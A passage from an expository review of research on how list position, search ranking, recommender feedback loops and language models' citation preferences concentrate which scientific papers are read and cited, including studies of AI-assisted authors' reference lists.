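Ranking would hardly matter if people looked through the whole list. To test whether they do, a researcher needs a list whose order is unrelated to the papers' quality.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, unintentionally produced such a list. Every Monday it emailed about 20 new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. It listed the papers in the order staff finished routine checks, such as whether the authors had disclosed their funding. Authors couldn't predict how long these checks would take, and the employee who made the list said none had ever asked about their place on it.

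Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015), in *It's Good to be First*, compared papers within the same week. Their main regression can be written as

ln(*V*) = *a* + *b* × *F* + controls + week effect

where *V* is a paper's views, downloads or citations, and *F* is 1 for the first paper in the email and 0 for the others. The controls include the number of authors and whether one of them was a star, meaning the author of an earlier working paper among the most cited 5%. The week effect is a fixed effect for each week.

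The first paper received 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations. These figures are *e*^*b* − 1, because the equation uses logarithms. Reading the values of *b* directly as percentages gives 33%, 29% and 27%, which slightly understates the effect.

The effects on views and downloads look reliable, but the effect on citations is much less certain. Its standard error is 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 69%. It was no longer statistically significant when Feenberg and colleagues compared only the first and second papers, though the estimate hardly changed. The estimate is also surprisingly large, since people find working papers in many ways other than a Monday email, and the email should therefore affect citations less than clicks. The true effect on citations may well be smaller than 27%.

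Below the top spot, each step down the list reduced views and downloads by about 1%, except that the last paper got more of both than the papers just above it. Placement below the top had no clear effect on citations. In the published version of the study, Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy subscribers look at the first few papers, and perhaps the last, until something else demands their attention. The first paper still got 26% more views from readers at universities, so expertise did little to reduce the effect. From September 2015 the NBER randomized the order separately in each email, so no paper came first for everyone.

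arXiv's daily announcements are a less clean experiment, because authors can aim for the top. Papers that arrive just after the deadline of 4 p.m. Eastern time go to the top of the next day's list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, found that astrophysicists submitted at least five times as many papers in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in other ten-minute periods outside that half hour. Authors who do this probably think their paper is good. They seem to be right, as the median paper from those ten minutes had 20 citations several years later, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after the deadline.

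Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that reached the top by accident, usually because few people had submitted early that day. The table shows the median gain for first-place papers over papers lower on the list.

| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, accidental only | Downloads, all first-place papers | Downloads, accidental only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
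| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

The accidental papers gained less in every case, which suggests that part of the overall gain came from authors promoting their best work. The remaining gain is still larger than the NBER estimate. One reason may be that arXiv's lists showed full abstracts, so only the first two papers fitted on a screen. The difference may also reflect small samples, since only 147 astrophysics papers landed in first place by accident over three years, so these figures are uncertain too. When Haque and Ginsparg pooled the top three places, accidental papers had a median of 12 citations, against 9 for papers in places 10 to 40.

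A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations. Some people read a reversed version of the list, including about 85% of the computer scientists who read it on the web at the time. Most alignment preprints are in computer science, so a study of position that assumed everyone sees the list in its original order could get the direction of the effect wrong.

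Unlike these lists, search results are meant to be ordered by relevance, so a searcher has good reason to start at the top. Haque and Ginsparg cite an analysis of search logs in which the chance of a click fell with rank *r* as *r*^−1.63. On that formula, the second result gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth gets 2%. Part of this drop must be due to relevance rather than position.

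An AI tool that reads search results for a user needn't stop after three papers, but its limit is stricter than a person's. Asta's cutoff is 50 passages, so the passage ranked 51st has almost no chance of reaching the user, whereas a patient person might have scrolled down to it.

### What Google Scholar puts first

According to its *About* page, Google Scholar ranks documents by their full text, where they appeared, who wrote them, and how often and how recently other scholarly works have cited them. The page doesn't give the weight of each factor. In a literature review on relevance ranking, Jordan (2023) found studies of only one academic search platform's ranking, Google Scholar's.

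Martín-Martín and colleagues tested how citations influence Google Scholar's ranking in *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (2017). They ran a search for each year from 1950 to 2013, with no topic entered, and collected the first 1,000 results from each search. Documents with more citations tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

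This shows how Google Scholar ranks papers when it has almost nothing but citations to use. A real search contains words, and a document that matches them well can rank above a better-known one that doesn't. If the student searches for "debate", thousands of documents match, and citations can make a large difference to their order. Few documents match "cross-examination in AI safety via debate", so a rarely cited one can still come first. Long, specific queries are therefore an easy way to counter a ranking that favors popular papers.

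Citation counts especially disadvantage forum posts, since they probably don't include links from other posts. A post that fifty alignment researchers have linked to can look less important than a preprint with five citations, even if the tool indexes both. The forums rank posts partly by readers' votes, which corrects this but favors authors and topics that are already popular there.

### When being shown first leads to more citations

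Recommender systems and search engines that use citation counts can create a feedback loop:

1. The tool puts the paper with the most citations first.
2. More people read the paper because it is first.
3. Some of those readers cite it.
4. The tool counts the new citations and keeps the paper first.

The NBER's email involved only the middle two steps. A paper's citations couldn't move it up the list, because the list was sent only once. The study therefore supports the claim that placement affects reading and, more weakly, that it affects citation, but it doesn't show that a small lead grows.

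Suppose ten papers are equally good, but one has 3 citations and the other nine have 2 each. The tool lists the most-cited paper first, and researchers cite that paper 1.3 times as often as each of the others, a slightly larger advantage than in the NBER study. Out of every 10.3 new citations, the first paper gets 1.3 and each of the others gets 1. On average, after 100 new citations, the first paper has 3 + 100 × 1.3/10.3 = 15.6 and each of the others has 2 + 100/10.3 = 11.7. If the order had no effect, the averages would be 13 and 12.

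The gap has grown from 1 citation to almost 4, but the leader, which started with 1.5 times as many citations as its rivals, now has only 1.33 times as many. With a fixed advantage, the gap keeps growing but the ratio settles at 1.3, so the leader stays modestly ahead without ever taking over.

The gap grows faster and faster only if the leader's advantage compounds. This can happen if the Matthew effect also applies, so that papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have. The table shows the average number of citations for the leader and for each other paper, assuming smooth growth.

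| New citations depend on | After 100 new citations | After 1,000 new citations | Ratio after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither position nor earlier citations | 13 and 12 | 103 and 102 | 1.01 |
| First position only | 15.6 and 11.7 | 129 and 99 | 1.30 |
| Earlier citations only | 17.3 and 11.5 | 146 and 97 | 1.50 |
| Both | 26.1 and 10.5 | 339 and 76 | 4.5 |

In the third row, the leader keeps its initial share and the ratio stays at 1.5. The ratio keeps rising only in the last row. It could also keep rising if the leader's advantage grew with its lead. In practice, the rise is slower because new papers appear, old ones go out of date, and Google Scholar ranks papers partly by how recently others cited them.

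Chance also affects which paper leads. If ten papers were equally likely to receive each new citation, each would get about 10 of the first 100, give or take 3, so a one-citation lead is easy to lose. Whichever paper overtakes the leader then gets the advantage. The loop can therefore make one of ten equal papers look like the standard reference.

In an experiment published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website with 48 unknown songs and divided about 14,000 participants into separate groups. In some groups, people could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. In those groups, downloads were more unequal, and different songs became hits in different groups. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those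 in between. The same may be true of papers of middling quality.

### Do recommender systems make everyone read the same things?

In 2009 Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar simulated shoppers who received recommendations based on past sales. The system had too little data to recommend products with few sales, so popular products became more popular. Individual shoppers could still buy a wider variety of products, because the system introduced each of them to something new, even though it introduced many of them to the same thing.

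Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated a later stage of the process, in which a system treats choices influenced by its own earlier recommendations as evidence of what people like. Users' choices became more alike than their tastes required, and the users weren't better off. Simulations like these show how such a feedback loop could work, but their results depend on how readily the simulated people accept recommendations.

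The best field evidence comes from an experiment that Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar published in 2019. A large North American retailer randomly assigned over a million customers to see recommendations or not. As the earlier model had predicted, recommendations made sales more concentrated overall, although individual customers didn't necessarily buy a narrower range. Niche products also sold more than they would have without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained even more.

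Whether this is harmful depends on what one cares about. If an obscure alignment paper gets ten readers instead of five while a famous one gets 400 instead of 100, the field's reading is more concentrated, but the obscure paper is also better known. If researchers have a fixed amount of time, however, spending more of it on the famous paper leaves less for other papers or other work.

Some evidence also suggests that following recommendations doesn't trap people in narrow tastes. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) followed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and found that the range of films it suggested narrowed slightly over time, but less for users who watched what it recommended than for those who ignored its recommendations. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

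None of these experiments involved research papers. Paper recommenders can use a new paper's text to match it to readers before anyone has cited it, which weakens the link between popularity and being shown. On the other hand, a citation stays in print and leads later readers to the same paper, whereas shoppers usually can't see what other customers bought.

AI tools may create a similar loop. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa expect that researchers will be more likely to cite papers they find in Asta's reports. Since the database behind Asta favors highly cited papers, those citations could help the same papers appear again, in addition to any bias toward popular work in the language model. But many papers that appear in one report are absent from the next, which should weaken the loop.

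Such a loop may also occur within a single automated research project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents develop methods to correct specific faults in language models. Before they begin, four "librarian" agents search the web for prior work, each on a different part of the topic, and write what they find into a shared survey. All the research agents work from this survey, so if the librarians overlook a method, every agent starts without it. The research agents can partly make up for such omissions by searching the web themselves and adding methods to the survey while they work.

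## Choosing papers: which ones language models cite

A language model can cite a paper from memory or choose it from candidates fetched by a search tool. When it cites from memory, famous papers have an advantage because its training text mentions them more often. When it chooses from search results, it may still favor some papers even if the tool hides how famous they are, and the reason could lie in their abstracts. A remedy for one kind of bias may therefore do nothing about the other.

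### Citing from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on papers from four large AI conferences by removing their citations and asking the model to suggest the missing references. The papers came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorized their reference lists. Its suggestions resembled the papers' actual references but leaned more towards highly cited work, even after controls for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same tendency, though their training data included the papers.

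The group's larger test, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), covered every field of research. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper itself had. GPT-4o returned about 274,500 references, and 43% of them matched a record in a large database. The true share is slightly higher, because a manual check of 58 unmatched references found that five existed.

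About 90% of the matched references were among the 10% most cited papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the authors' own references.

That comparison can slightly exaggerate GPT-4o's preference for highly cited papers. Suppose a paper has 20 references, and GPT-4o suggests 20, of which 8 exist. Those 8 are probably the ones it recalls best, while the paper's own 20 include obscure ones. Algaba and colleagues therefore also compared the 8 with the paper's 8 most cited references. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited in most fields, but the difference was not statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine. Philosophy had only 15 papers in the sample, so its result means little. Medicine was one of the largest fields, so the preference there may mostly reflect which papers the model can recall.

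Only 9% of GPT-4o's matched references were on the reference list of the paper in question, so it was not reciting those lists. The matched references were still on topic, since their titles, measured by embeddings, were about as close to the paper as those of the paper's own references. GPT-4o also repeated references across papers, with 29% of the matched references overlapping.

Tian, Liu and Bu (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 papers in each of four branches of AI, and found no extra preference for highly cited work. But they compared the answers with 50 classics that they had picked largely by citation count, so the recommended papers could hardly have been more highly cited. They also discarded every recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false. Their result is compatible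 with the Brussels group's, since the models could favor papers that are cited more than those in a normal reference list but less than the classics.

### Newer models, and references that don't exist

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Most of the models were newer than GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. He looked up 69,557 references in three databases. The references he could confirm had a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for papers in these fields. Between 77% and 92% were open access, compared with roughly half of all published work.

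The table shows the two models with the highest medians and the two with the lowest. The other six had medians between 630 and 743.

| Model | Median citations | Open access | Unconfirmed, strict matching | Unconfirmed, looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1,133 | 90% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,036 | 92% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 362 | 77% | 57% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 359 | 78% | 47% | 24% |

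The prompts explain part of the large gap in citations between the papers the models named and the rest of their fields. Naser asked for the "most important and influential papers" on a topic or for its "most significant recent advances". A professor who answered those questions well would also name papers with far more citations than the median. The figures also may not reflect memory alone. Overall, 42% of references were unconfirmed, below the rate for either type of memory prompt (55% for older classics, 74% for recent work), so the total seems to include a separate task in which the models chose from a list of real papers.

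Comparisons between models are safer, because all ten got the same prompts. The preference for popular work was weakest in Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, which also fabricated the most references under looser matching. Under strict matching, Haiku 4.5 still fabricated the most, but Kimi K2.5 ranked in the middle. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as the others, perhaps because they named only papers they could recall reliably, which would tend to be famous. If so, a model can avoid inventing papers partly by citing well-known work. DeepSeek V3.1 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, however, because it had the third-lowest fabrication rate under strict matching but only an average preference for popular papers.

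Many unconfirmed references are real papers with a garbled title or author, which is why the rates drop so much under looser matching. AI had the lowest rate of the four fields, 27% under strict matching, and its 25 topics included alignment techniques for language models. Naser also concluded that models don't invent references unless someone asks for them, but in that part of his test he instructed the models not to cite anything.

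References were more likely to exist when several models agreed on them. A title named by only one model matched a real paper 17% of the time, compared with 96% for a title named by at least three. Keeping only the references that three assistants agree on would leave few fabrications, but probably also few obscure papers, since several models are more likely to name famous ones. Retrieval is a better solution, but the model must still choose among the real papers it retrieves.

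### Choosing from a list of real papers

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, isolated how language models choose which papers to cite. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure and famous papers. They kept the real titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented surnames, assigned the years at random, and removed the journals and citation counts.

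Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then answered 120 prompts each. Every prompt came with a panel of 30 papers, drawn at random from the full set of 120 papers. Half of the prompts asked for a short review and half for an argument in favor of a position, always on the same broad topic, and the model could cite at most ten papers. The random panels replaced a search engine, so no paper had an advantage from indexing or ranking. The team removed citations to anything outside the panel, which made up at most 1.2% of any model's references.

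Some papers would get more citations than others even if a model picked at random. To find out how many more, Alemohammad and colleagues randomly drew as many papers from each prompt's panel as the model had cited, and repeated this 150 times.

In the baseline, a paper has a 1 in 4 chance of being in a panel and then a 1 in 3 chance of being one of the ten cited, so its chance of being cited is 1 in 12 per prompt. Over 120 prompts it gets 10 citations on average, give or take 3. The twelve luckiest papers, a tenth of the set, get 15 or 16 each, so they receive 15.6% of all citations rather than 10%.

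The real models gave the top twelve papers between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of all citations. For Gemini, that is about 30 citations per paper, although an average paper appeared in only 30 panels. The Herfindahl index of concentration was 0.0091 under random choice and between 0.0120 and 0.0157 for the models. This is equivalent to spreading citations equally over 110 papers under random choice, and over 64 to 83 papers for the models.

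Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited. If a model chose papers at random, the chance of a given paper going uncited would be (11/12)^120, or about 3 in 100,000, and none of 4,000 random reruns left more than one paper uncited. Luck therefore can't explain the omissions, and each model must have consistently favored some papers over others, which is all "preference" means here.

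The effect disappeared in pilot runs without the limit of ten. The models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the distribution was statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The models may still have had the same preferences, which are hard to detect when so few papers are left out. Either way, a reader sees most of the papers cited.

### How much the models agree

If each model favored different papers, using several models would even out their preferences. To test whether the models differed in this way, Alemohammad and colleagues scored every paper for each model as how often the model cited the paper when it appeared, minus how often random choice would have. They then compared the eleven lists of 120 scores.

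The average correlation between two models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Models from the same company agreed only somewhat more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). In a principal component analysis, the single pattern that explained the most variation accounted for 68% to 73% of it. The models also agreed on individual decisions, and in 19% of cases all eleven left out a paper they had been shown. If each model had independently had a 1 in 3 chance of citing it, this would have happened about 1% of the time.

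The team measured how much mixing models helps by counting the papers that two bibliographies have in common. Two random bibliographies of ten papers out of 120 share 10 × 10/120 = 0.83 papers on average. Two by the same model shared about half a paper more. This extra overlap, or excess, is more than it sounds, because two panels had only 7.5 papers in common on average, which gave a model few opportunities to cite the same paper in both bibliographies. It is proportional to the excess in the Herfindahl index.

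Suppose all models have equally strong preferences and any two of them correlate at *r*. An even mix of *L* models then keeps the following share of the excess:

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*L*

Adding models shrinks only the second term, which covers what the models don't share. With *r* = 0.71 and eleven models, the formula gives 74%, close to the 72% that Alemohammad and colleagues measured. With an unlimited number of such models, it would still give 71%.

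The best uneven mix did better, keeping 55% of the average model's excess on prompts the team had not used to find it. It contained only the three models that concentrated least. Using the best single model kept 60%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the models that concentrated most, and diversity added little. The experiment can't show whether researchers' own reference lists are becoming more alike as a result, because that would take field data on authors.

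### The comparison with experts

The models might agree because some papers suit the topic better, in which case experts should make similar choices. Eight researchers who knew the literature on knowledge distillation worked through 53 of the 120 prompts, with the same panels and the same limit. The experts only selected papers, whereas the models had written whole reviews, so Alemohammad and colleagues also reran the models with instructions to return only a list. The table compares the results on these 53 prompts. Random choice is more concentrated here than on all 120 prompts because each paper appears fewer times, so chance has a larger effect.

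| | Share of citations to the top tenth | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18–19% | 1–2 |
| Experts | 18.9% | 2 |
| Models writing reviews | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Models only selecting | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |

The rerun rules out the writing task as the cause, since most models' citations were at least as concentrated without it. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, never cited 53 of the 120 papers.

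The experts' choices looked random and overlapped with the models' choices no more than chance would predict. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models' shared preference does not reflect relevance that any competent reader would recognize.

The expert results are the weakest part of the study because one person did 41 of the 53 prompts. The other seven experts' choices also looked random when the team analyzed them separately, but they covered only 12 prompts. The team estimates that the experts could share a preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's without it being detected, and calls this a sensitivity bound rather than a formal confidence limit. That figure compares variances. In standard deviations, which are in the same units as the scores, the bound is 27%, so the experts could have shared a modest preference.

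It is also unclear that experts' choices should look random. All 53 prompts had the same broad topic, and nearly every paper fitted it, so there was no correct set of ten. Someone who sees the same papers ten times may vary the selection just to avoid repetition. And if some of the papers are better than others, a careful reader will keep choosing them, which would also concentrate citations. The study provides good evidence that the models favor the same papers, but it doesn't show that those papers are the wrong ones.

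### What the models respond to

The preferences follow the text of the title and abstract. Alemohammad and colleagues moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different surname, year and panels, and reran GPT-5 mini. About 97% of a paper's citation rate moved with its text. They also had all eleven models paraphrase the 120 abstracts. Four of the versions changed the wording thoroughly and kept the meaning, and GPT-5 mini's preferences among these were almost identical to its original ones, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 after correction for noise.

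The invented surname and year accounted for about 5% of the differences between papers in GPT-5 mini's choices. Most of that came from the surname, even though it was drawn at random. The effect was about half as large in GPT-4.1 mini.

The models tended to favor papers about the core method over papers about applications. The team counted words such as "teacher", "student" and "logit" in each paper's text and subtracted the count of words such as "video", "speech" and "medical". The resulting index had a correlation of 0.54 with the average model's preferences and 0.26 with the experts' choices. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* scored highest on the index, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D scored lowest. Some of this may be ordinary relevance, since the prompts asked about knowledge distillation in general. The index is also only a rough description, because the team chose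 the words after seeing the results.

### When the models' own papers join the list

Alemohammad and colleagues also looked at what might happen as AI-written papers fill the literature. After the first round, they added the model's 120 new papers to the collection, drew new panels and repeated the process. By the twelfth round, the collection had 1,440 papers, 120 of them real. The team used only eight models because the three Claude models could not keep to the limit of ten throughout these rounds.

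The panels were still drawn at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again, unlike in the feedback loop between ranking and citation. But real papers became rarer, falling from an average of 30 per panel in the first round to 2.4 in the last. When a real paper appeared, the models cited it 33% of the time in the first round and 63% in the last, with one model reaching 92%. Random choice would have kept the rate near 32%. Real papers' share of all citations still fell from 100% to 16% because they appeared so rarely.

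A fixed preference for real papers can produce both changes. When a panel contains 30 real papers, they compete with each other for ten places, but when it contains two, each competes almost entirely with generated papers, which it tends to beat. The team tested this by comparing the same paper in different panels within the same round. Each additional real paper in the panel lowered that paper's chance of being cited by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model, although the effect was not statistically significant for two of the eight models.

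Competition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the second round, when half the collection was real, the models cited real and generated papers equally often. The gap appeared only in later rounds. In the last round, the models cited the oldest generated papers 40% of the times they appeared, and most newer ones about 28% of the time. Later generated papers may have been worse, since the models wrote them partly from other generated papers. The team acknowledges that it can't separate a preference for real papers from a difference in quality.

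### Two explanations for the shared preference

The models may have learned researchers' citation habits from their training text, which shows which papers get cited and what those papers are about. They could then reproduce these habits even without seeing citation counts. In that case, hiding authors and journals doesn't remove the influence of fame, because a model can recognize a paper, or a kind of paper, from its content. The paraphrases make word-for-word recall unlikely, but they don't rule out this recognition.

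Alternatively, models trained by different companies may have learned similar standards for what is worth citing. This would be less worrying if the standards were good. Alemohammad and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations, and note that their measurements hold under either.

The later rounds are probably only weak evidence that the models absorbed a consensus about which papers to cite. Nobody had ever cited the generated papers, so agreement about them would have to come from judgment. Each model favored some generated papers over others, but the correlation between models was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers. However, each model wrote 120 papers a round and the collection grew by only 120, so each model apparently had its own collection. If the models were judging different papers, the low correlation is little evidence about their judgment. A better test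 would give every model the same set of human-written papers from after its training data ended, before anyone had cited them.

### A review of alignment research with room for ten references

Nobody has repeated the experiment with alignment papers, so what it implies for an alignment review is an inference. Suppose a tool finds 30 papers on debate but can cite only ten. If the models share a preference here too, assistants from different companies will tend to choose the same papers, probably those whose abstracts describe the core method. They will also tend to omit the same papers, such as those that apply debate to a particular problem or approach it from another field. A reader may take this agreement as a sign that researchers agree about which work is important.

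The papers left out may be the ones that settle whether an idea works. Suppose two of the 30 papers report that debate failed. A random choice of ten would miss both 44% of the time (20/30 × 19/29). Three assistants that each chose ten at random, independently, would all miss both only 8% of the time. If they all chose the same ten, the chance would still be 44%, or higher if they shared a preference against such papers. Even if an assistant includes one of the two, it may soften the paper's criticism in its summary.

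The student's question about cross-examination was narrower than anything in the experiment. A specific question makes some papers better choices than others, so a model's general preference should matter less. But the work she needed was a forum post, and posts usually have no abstract. The experiment used only titles and abstracts, so it doesn't show how often a model would choose a post listed among 29 papers.

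For a broad question, asking for a longer list should help more than asking a second assistant, because the concentration disappeared when the list had no limit but mostly remained when models were mixed. The reader could ask for all 30 candidates, with a line on each, and cut the list to ten herself.

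## Whether researchers who use AI cite a narrower literature

The largest study of what AI users read and cite found that their references became slightly newer and no more famous, even though language models favor famous papers when they cite from memory. Models that choose from a list also tend to pick the same papers. If researchers accepted these choices, their reference lists should become more conventional and more alike.

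In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues compared visits to arXiv before and after a search engine gained a chatbot. They also compared authors' references before and after those authors began writing with AI.

### Bing visitors before and after the chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which combined the Bing search engine with the language model GPT-4. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, each with a user ID and the site that had sent the visitor. They compared how reading changed after the release among visitors from Bing and among visitors from Google. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as new material on arXiv.

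Suppose visitors from Google opened 100 books before the chatbot's release and 110 after it, while visitors from Bing opened 100 and then 139. Under the method's assumption that Bing visits would otherwise have grown by the same 10% as Google visits, Bing visitors would have opened 110 books without the chatbot. They opened 139, and 139/110 = 1.26, so the method attributes a 26% rise to the chatbot.

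The estimate for books was 26.3%. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can bring up passages buried in long texts. Bing visitors also opened newer and less-cited work. Its median age was 0.18 years (about two months) lower.

Bing Chat arrived on a known date, so the team didn't have to guess who had started using AI and when. But the records show only that a visitor came from Bing. Many of these visitors probably ignored the chatbot, in which case its effect on those who used it was larger than the estimate. The chatbot may also have attracted people to Bing whose reading habits were already different.

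### Authors before and after they began writing with AI

The second comparison covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To find AI users, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. If a later abstract resembled the rewrites closely enough, they counted its author as an AI user from then on. They then compared how the references of AI users and of similar non-users changed over time.

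| | Books cited | Median age of references | Citation impact of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +11.9% | −0.379 years | −2.34% |
| arXiv | +14.1% | −0.436 years | −4.29% |
| bioRxiv | +7.8% | −0.222 years | −0.80% |
| SSRN | +2.5% (not significant) | −0.422 years | −0.92% (not significant) |

Citation impact is the average of log(citations + 1) over an author's references. The changes are small. The last two columns may partly reflect the same shift, because newer papers have had less time to gather citations.

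Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim a causal effect. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the data don't record. The detector analyzes only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used AI, and misses people who edit the model's text heavily. It also detects only the use of AI in writing, so a researcher who polishes her English with ChatGPT but finds all her papers through Google Scholar counts as an AI user. If she also moved to a newer subject around the time she started using ChatGPT, her references would become more recent for reasons unrelated to AI.

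The team left core AI subfields out of the sample so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the results. Most alignment preprints belong to those subfields, so the findings may not apply to them.

Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, used the same data on AI users to study how isolated their references are. They call a citation generalizing if the citing paper cites none of the cited work's own references and none of the other papers that cite that work. For example, a biologist makes a generalizing citation by citing one statistics paper for a method and nothing related to that paper. Generalizing citations became more common after authors' first detected AI use, by 0.05 standard deviations on arXiv, 0.12 on bioRxiv and 0.08 on SSRN.

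Fang and Evans think AI may be helping ideas move between fields, though they warn that the comparison doesn't prove it. The same pattern would appear if authors pasted in a chatbot's suggestions without reading the surrounding literature.

### Two studies of AI as a research method

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63% and reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. James Evans, who started the dispute over online journals, co-wrote the study, which *Nature* published in January 2026.

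The study identifies papers that used AI methods in the research itself, not papers whose authors used AI to search the literature. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding computer science. A paper counts as AI research if its title or abstract indicates that the work used an AI method, and only 0.75% of the papers qualified. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are much older than chatbots. A chemistry paper that uses a neural network to predict the properties of molecules counts even if its author found every reference without AI, but choosing references with ChatGPT does not make a paper count.

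To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding and calculated the diameter of the region that a batch of papers covers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Because this compares two groups of papers, it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than before. A University of Chicago summary makes this distinction unclear by describing a shrinking of the topics "studied overall". The best explanation Hao and colleagues found is that AI methods need a lot of data, so researchers who use them choose topics where data are plentiful.

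The 22% figure measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other, which they do less often when that work is an AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe this result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. However, they also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of subjects, so their authors may have less reason to cite each other. Fang and Evans treat a very similar pattern as a sign that ideas are spreading between fields.

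Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a comparable concentration across 46 fields, using 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI-based works about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. AI methods define a few of the database's topics, which may explain some of this gap. The study also counts works as AI-based when they use AI to collect or analyze data. It doesn't measure literature search with a chatbot, which it mentions as a separate use that requires little engagement with AI.

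An AI review that cites either study as evidence about AI search tools has therefore misread it.

### Breadth for one researcher and for all of them

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI directs researchers to a more diverse body of knowledge. But their measures describe the average reference, and none counts how many different papers AI users cite as a group.

Suppose 100 researchers each cite 20 papers. Ten are classics that all of them cite, with 1,000 citations each. The other ten are papers that no one else in the group cites, with 100 citations each. Then they all start using the same AI tool, which suggests the same ten recent papers to everyone, with 50 citations each. Each researcher adds those ten and drops ten others: five classics, the same five for everyone, and five of the papers only she cited.

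| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations of a reference | 550 | 300 |
| Papers that any two lists share | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Different papers cited by the group | 1,010 | 515 |

Every researcher now cites newer and less famous work, as in the field data, but the group as a whole cites about half as many papers. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with a similar result, in which ideas from AI improved people's individual creative work but made the pieces more similar to one another.

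Whether this has happened to citations is unknown, but one large study looked for it in the subjects of papers. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analyzed the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they drew random pairs of papers and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

distance = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

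For each term, *p* is its share of all the terms in the first paper, *q* is its share in the second, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*. The distance is 0 if both papers use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common.

In physics and mathematics, the average distance hardly changed. Computer science papers grew more alike throughout the decade, but the trend did not speed up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of that convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases from sections such as those on licensing and authors' contributions.

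This is fairly good evidence against a large, sudden narrowing of subjects by 2025. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because the study has no comparison group without AI. The study also can't rule out that papers increasingly cite the same works, since two papers on different subjects can share references on methods.

Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists were getting longer in all five disciplines. Alemohammad and colleagues found no extra concentration when the number of references was not limited, so a model's preferences may have less influence on what gets cited if lists keep getting longer.

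### Why the experiments and the field data differ

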